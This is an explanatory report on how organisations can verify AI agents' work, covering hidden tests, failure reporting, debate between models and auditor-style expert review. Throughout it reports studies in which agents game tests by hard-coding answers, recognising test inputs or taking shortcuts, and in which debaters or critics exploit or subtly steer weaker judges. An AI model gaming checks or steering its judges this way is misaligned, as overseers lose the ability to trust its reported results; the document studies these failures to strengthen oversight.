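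Hidden tests can also miss shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested Claude Code on 145 programming problems with sound tests. Six solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and two of those were honest attempts. Another three passed every test with shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. AI judges that read the code were better than hidden tests at identifying reward hacking. A company can reject the six solutions that failed without knowing why they failed, but the reason matters when deciding whether to change the agent or its instructions.

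Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests from agents cut successful cheating to nearly zero. It also lowered performance on ordinary tasks, because agents use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored that performance, though some could still write code that recognised the test inputs.

A held-out check also becomes less useful if the company keeps acting on its results. If the company sends the spreadsheet back until it passes the held-out check, it is selecting for work that passes that check, and the accepted work will include more errors that the check misses. Telling the agent which rows failed makes the problem worse.

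One remedy is to change the check by having the lawyer classify new files for each job, or by applying a random selection of criteria. If the company applies 4 of 12 criteria, an agent that doesn't know which ones has a reason to meet all 12. But a spreadsheet that fails 2 of the 12 still has a 42% chance of passing. Scores from different selections are also harder to compare, and changing the selection won't reveal a fault that none of the 12 criteria covers.

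### Letting an agent report failure

Agents are more likely to cheat when a faulty check rejects honest work. In experiments by Gabor and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers directly into its code in 1 of 145 problems with sound tests, but in 4 of 9 problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. An agent in this situation is most useful when it reports that the check is wrong.

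Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help when they found an error in the task. This lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Gomez tested a similar option on eight newer models, using nine problems with defective tests. Some agents had a tool for reporting defects to an independent authority, some had a written policy that prohibited changing tests or hard-coding answers, and some had both.

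| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against reward hacking | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

The combination didn't measurably reduce the share of problems that agents solved or increase the cost. Six of the eight models stopped reward hacking, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The test used only nine problems, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

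Permission to stop isn't always enough. Vaid's agents had it too, and most still cheated after seeing a cheat accepted. The company also has to act on the reports it receives. Suppose a test is faulty, and each agent reports the fault 95% of the time and cheats the other 5%. If the company ignores the reports and keeps starting new agents until one passes, it has a 64% chance of accepting a cheat within 20 attempts.

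## Checking work the evaluator cannot follow

The company can act on an agent's report of a faulty test because somebody can read the test and check the report. But some work is too long or specialised for anyone at the company to follow, even when the agent hides nothing. Suppose the head of purchasing asks for a five-year plan covering all 4,000 supplier contracts, and the agent returns 300 pages of forecasts and simulations and predicts savings of $6 million.

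### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand. Someone who tries each prime in turn will test 23 of them before finding that 83 × 97 works. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. For factors hundreds of digits long, the multiplication still takes a computer a fraction of a second, while the search can take an enormous amount of computing.

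If all work were like this, a requester would only need to recognise a good answer, not produce one. The blog post *Automation and Validation* points out that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its user can identify the other 10%. But even factoring is easy to check only when the agent finds factors. If the agent correctly says that 8,053 is prime, no single multiplication will confirm it, so mathematicians have had to invent separate methods for checking such claims.

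In *Ascertaining Learning*, an essay on university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. Substituting a claimed solution into an equation is a bounded check, which a student can do without knowing how to solve the equation. Deciding whether an equation is the right model of a growing population is unbounded, because there is nothing to substitute the answer into. Osano argues that an unbounded check takes about as much competence as doing the work, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

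Most research plans have no bounded check. To judge whether an experiment would answer its question, an evaluator has to know what else could produce the same result and which methods have already failed. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they could dismiss the ones that models designed. Long analyses have the same problem. Someone could confirm every figure in the five-year plan and still not notice that it treats haulage prices as independent, when a rise in fuel costs would push them all up at once.

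Evaluators may also not realise that they cannot follow the work. Osano cites research in which students' confidence that they had understood technical material was only weakly related to how well they had understood it. Undergraduates judging whether a proof is valid may go by its format and symbols instead of its logic.

Osano advises students to delegate only what they can verify independently. That rule makes sense for people who are still learning, but it would prevent a company from hiring a tax lawyer whose work it couldn't check. Companies routinely rely on such work and use other kinds of evidence to judge it.

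### Partial substitutes for understanding

A certificate lets an evaluator check an answer without knowing how anyone found it. Suppose part of the plan is choosing which contracts to renegotiate. In a small version of this problem, staff have 60 hours and four contracts to choose from.

| Contract | Expected saving | Hours needed | Cost of hours at $1,500 each | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
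| A | $90,000 | 30 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| B | $60,000 | 30 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| C | $50,000 | 50 | $75,000 | −$25,000 |
| D | $20,000 | 40 | $60,000 | −$40,000 |

The agent chooses A and B, which save $150,000. To show that no other choice saves more, it supplies one extra number, an imaginary price of $1,500 an hour. Any choice saves the cost of its hours at that price plus the total of its figures in the last column. The hours can't cost more than 60 × $1,500, or $90,000, and the figures in the last column can't add more than $60,000, so no choice can save more than $150,000.

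For 4,000 contracts, this check still takes one pass down a spreadsheet, although there are far too many possible choices to check individually. The limit may then be somewhat higher than the plan's saving, but the company could be missing at most the difference. The certificate assumes that the expected savings and hours are right. *Automation and Validation* describes a worse case of the same problem, in which the formal guarantee for collision-avoidance software held only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude.

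The company could also mix in questions whose answers it knows. If it hides 30 settled renewal decisions among 300 new ones and the agent gets all 30 right, the company can use the formula for a clean sample to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 10%. This assumes that the agent can't recognise the old decisions and that the new ones are no harder. The second assumption is doubtful, because the old decisions are ones that somebody could work out or that events have since settled.

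Agreement between independent attempts is another kind of evidence, and its strength depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. Suppose two attempts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong attempts always agree, so an answer they share is right 84% of the time. If the answer is a dollar amount and two wrong attempts match only one time in ten, a shared answer is right 98% of the time. Neither percentage applies if the attempts share a source of error, such as the same faulty price forecast.

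Later outcomes can settle what nobody could judge in advance, but five years is a long wait, so the company can ask for predictions it can check sooner. If the plan gives each of 60 suppliers a 70% chance of accepting a lower price this quarter, about 42 should accept. If the suppliers decide separately, chance would rarely move the total by more than about seven, so if only 25 accept, something is wrong with the forecast. If 41 accept, that mildly supports the forecast but is little evidence about prices in year five.

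Finally, the company could have several people each assess one part of the work. This assumes that they can recognise a bad part without seeing the rest. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. More parts also mean more chances of a false rejection, as with a rubric that has too many essential criteria.

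### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, picks the winner. If the five-year plan depends on whether the company can leave its main haulage contract in 2028 without a penalty, the two models could argue opposite sides of that question.

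1. Model A answers yes and model B answers no. Each wins only if the judge picks its answer.
2. A quotes clause 9, which lets either party leave on six months' notice.
3. B replies that the second amendment deleted clause 9.
4. A replies that the second amendment applies only to the German depots.
5. The judge reads the sentence that sets out where the amendment applies, and decides.

The judge has read one sentence instead of a long contract and all its amendments, and hasn't had to trust either model. When an argument is long, the models can narrow the dispute by repeated halving. If A sets out 1,000 steps, B says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this with the half B chose. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

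This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. B has to be able to find A's mistake, and the judge has to recognise it once B points it out.

### Early experiments with a text the judge could not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges took part in an arrangement called consultancy, in which they questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

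*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters and both human and AI judges.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
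| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the first row, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much less effective at deceiving judges. Judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), which helps explain why debate brought no gain in the second row.

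The mistakes suggest that debate could improve with practice. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. When the judge had a single adviser instead, the most common problem was failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a more skilful adviser would probably make this worse. When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, judges similarly became more accurate with debaters and less accurate with advisers.

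However, these judges lacked information as well as ability, and two opponents quoting a story will reveal more of it than one adviser. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks such as maths and logic, in which the judge saw everything that the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate still beat a single adviser but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. With debate, one AI judge improved, another showed no significant change, and the weakest did worse. When judges could not see a source text, debate helped most of them, but they did better still when they read the text themselves.

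A single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is also an easy baseline to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made a fairer comparison using cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges believed a lone adviser about as readily when it was mistaken as when it was correct. When a second model argued against the answer, judges rejected mistaken answers much more often, but they also accepted somewhat fewer correct ones.

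### Newer results

Later studies with human judges have been fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

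The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison between the two methods is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be chance. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-answer questions is also a weak safeguard. Confidence helped somewhat to identify the better verdicts. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75% for the roughly one quarter who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

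AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that could be chance. Adding more AI judges didn't help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a lone correct judge gave in more often than a lone incorrect one. In panels of different models, the lone incorrect judge gave in more often.

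Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for some of these differences. They studied five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three pairs, where the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of testing them.

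Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one critique from an AI reviewer may give most of the benefit at lower cost. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company can test both conditions on problems with known answers before it pays for a critic.

Debate may be more useful in training, where a model can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the only reward. When the model trained alone, the judge approved more and more of its answers even as they got worse. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

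The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but a short critique may leave out details the judge needs.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

Halving an argument until one step remains works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Suppose A presents a 1,000-step argument that the plan will save $6 million. The company spends only $5 million on the contracts the plan covers, so B is sure the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is faulty. If B guesses, the chance of picking the faulty step is 1 in 1,000. A can defend any other step, so the judge would see B lose. A may not know where the mistake is either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. B could win here by pointing to the $5 million, but a debater often has no such simple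 rebuttal.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), B estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the mistake. A can then dispute any estimate. In this example, B could give every step a 99.9% chance, which implies about one mistake somewhere in the argument. If A doesn't know which step is wrong either, A can't reliably show that any particular estimate is too low.

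The method assumes that honest arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probability estimates for an argument's steps don't greatly change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 essential steps isn't stable. If each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37% chance, and raising each estimate by 0.1 percentage points makes the conclusion certain. An honest debater therefore needs a stable argument, such as one with several separate lines of evidence, and not every true claim has one.

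Other work by Brown-Cohen concerns how much the human has to do. A 2024 version of debate lets B stop the argument at any step, so the human judges only that step, however long the argument is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out a form of this version in which settling that step can take tens of millions of samples of human judgment, so the 2024 result is about what is possible in principle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to inspect very little of a well-designed debate. If a circuit of a million components could answer the question, 23 bits (yes-or-no facts) from the debate are enough. The proof doesn't measure how hard each bit is for a person to assess.

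### Correct verdicts that still influence the judge

Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win honestly and still steer the judge on another matter. In their example, a debater who argues that a bridge is unsafe may be right, but can choose evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. Similarly, a model that argues for leaving a supplier could make only true claims and still choose examples that favour one replacement.

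They analyse this mathematically using the 2024 version of debate, in which A states a probability at each step. A can shift every probability in one direction by too little for B to challenge. The judge learns almost nothing from one shifted probability, but the hints accumulate over the debate. Until the judge has learned all it can, the amount of hidden information grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the bias.

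Their partial remedy lets B challenge A's average error over many steps as well as the error in a single step. To detect a bias a tenth as large, B needs 100 times as many steps, which gives the judge more to check. The remedy limits only the kind of shading they studied, and they didn't test whether real models do it. A company could also have one person judge the debate and pass only the verdict to the decision-maker. Holland and colleagues mention restricting access to the transcript as one option.

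### An interactive proof with a fallible human

The mathematical work on debate usually assumes that people answer simple questions correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, represents human judgment as a function that returns yes or no for any question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc allow the human to make mistakes. They adapt the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. In their version, an AI model makes a claim, and a person checks details of it over several rounds. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed.

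Two limits on error determine how much evidence each round provides. Let *q* be the highest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person does it properly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does it properly. In the worst case, a check done badly always passes, so the chance that a false claim survives the round is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a check catches a false claim half the time when done properly, and the person does it properly 90% of the time. A false claim then has at most a 55% chance of surviving one check. Its chance of surviving two is at most 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and its chance of surviving six is at most 2.8%. If the company will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, six passed checks are enough.

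But each check can also reject a true claim. With *c* at 90%, the method guarantees only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that a true claim survives all six rounds, even if the AI answers every question adequately. If the person does each check properly 99% of the time, five rounds are enough, and a true claim has at least a 95% chance of surviving them. Making each check easier to do can therefore be more useful than adding checks.

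Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give an example in which several small checks work better than one thorough one. A person must check whether an AI correctly multiplied two large tables of numbers, with at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong result. Redoing the whole multiplication properly would catch any error, but they assume the person manages this only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a risk of up to 6.2%. Five short randomised checks, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time, reduce the risk to 3.3%. This comparison depends on their assumptions about human reliability, because redoing the multiplication would also meet the limit if it were somewhat less taxing.

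Like any random sample, these checks are poor at finding a rare fault. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each round. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. If checks are 90% reliable, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. Checking the whole list twice would be quicker, since it takes 200 checks and leaves a 1% chance of missing the fault if the two readings err independently.

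The rounds don't have to be independent, but the limit on a false claim's chance of surviving has to hold in every round, whatever happened in the earlier ones. This is because its chance of surviving ten rounds is its chance of surviving the first, times its chance of surviving the second given that it survived the first, and so on. As with reviewers that share blind spots, repetition doesn't help against errors that no check can detect. If the checks can't detect half of all false claims and always catch the rest, a false claim's chance of surviving ten rounds is still 50%, not the roughly 0.1% it would be if the rounds were independent.

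This could happen if a reviewer keeps asking the same question in different words, or misunderstands a term in the first round and never realises it. The AI's answers could also lead the reviewer toward questions the AI can answer well. As a remedy, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose drawing a fixed share of the questions at random from a complete list that the reviewer wrote beforehand. The reviewer can use the other questions to follow up anything suspicious. If half the questions in the earlier example are random and the others catch nothing, the reviewer needs 12 passed checks instead of 6.

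The company could list every contract term and price that the five-year plan relies on and check a random selection. This method can't test whether the forecasts are sensible, because no such list covers that, so nobody can say how likely a check is to expose a bad forecast.

The study used simulations with no human participants or prescribed checks, in which one AI model questioned another about its answers to exam questions. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than 90% of the wrong answers that a stronger model was told to defend. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the stronger model's wrong answers and 25% of its right ones unchanged, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

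### How auditors rely on specialists

Auditors often have to rely on work they can't do themselves, such as an actuary's estimate of what a company owes in future pensions. When an auditor brings in an expert, International Standard on Auditing 620 (ISA 620) requires the auditor to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, learn enough about the field to assess the work, and agree with the expert on what the work will cover. The auditor must then consider whether the conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether important assumptions and methods are reasonable, and whether important source data are relevant, complete and accurate.

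A single assumption can change a result substantially even when the arithmetic is correct. A pension payment of $1 million due in 20 years counts as a debt of $456,000 today at an interest rate of 4%, but only $377,000 at 5%. An auditor who can't follow the actuary's model can still compare the rate with current bond yields and check the list of pensioners against the payroll.

| What the auditor evaluates | Evidence about an actuary | Evidence about the agent that wrote the five-year plan |
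|---|---|---|
| Competence | Qualifications and earlier work | Results on similar decisions that the company has already settled |
| Objectivity | Financial interests and ties to the client | Its developer's ties to suppliers, and what its training rewarded |
| Assumptions and methods | Interest rate and life expectancy | Price forecasts and how the simulation links them |
| Source data | List of pensioners | Contracts, amendments and invoices |

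The checks on source data apply to an agent almost unchanged, and they may be easier because its log lists every file it opened. The checks on assumptions apply too, provided that the agent lists its assumptions and someone knows the field well enough to notice what is missing. The company can also change an assumption and rerun the simulation in minutes, whereas an actuary might charge for another week's work.

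Competence is harder to establish. A professional qualification is useful because people who can pass the exams can usually do the related work. An AI model's abilities are less even, and a model that codes well may still design poor experiments. Test results also apply only to the version tested, which the developer may replace the following month.

Objectivity is the hardest criterion to apply to an AI agent. An auditor can ask an actuary about conflicts of interest, and an actuary who lies risks losing the right to practise. An agent has no licence to lose, and its answer would itself need checking. Even if the agent's developer has no connection with any supplier, training may have taught the agent to produce work that looks good to graders.

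Under ISA 620, an auditor who uses an expert's work remains solely responsible for the audit opinion. If the auditor finds that work inadequate, they must agree on further work with the expert or carry out other procedures. The head of purchasing could similarly change each of the plan's assumptions in turn to see which affects the $6 million most, then pay an outside economist to assess that one.
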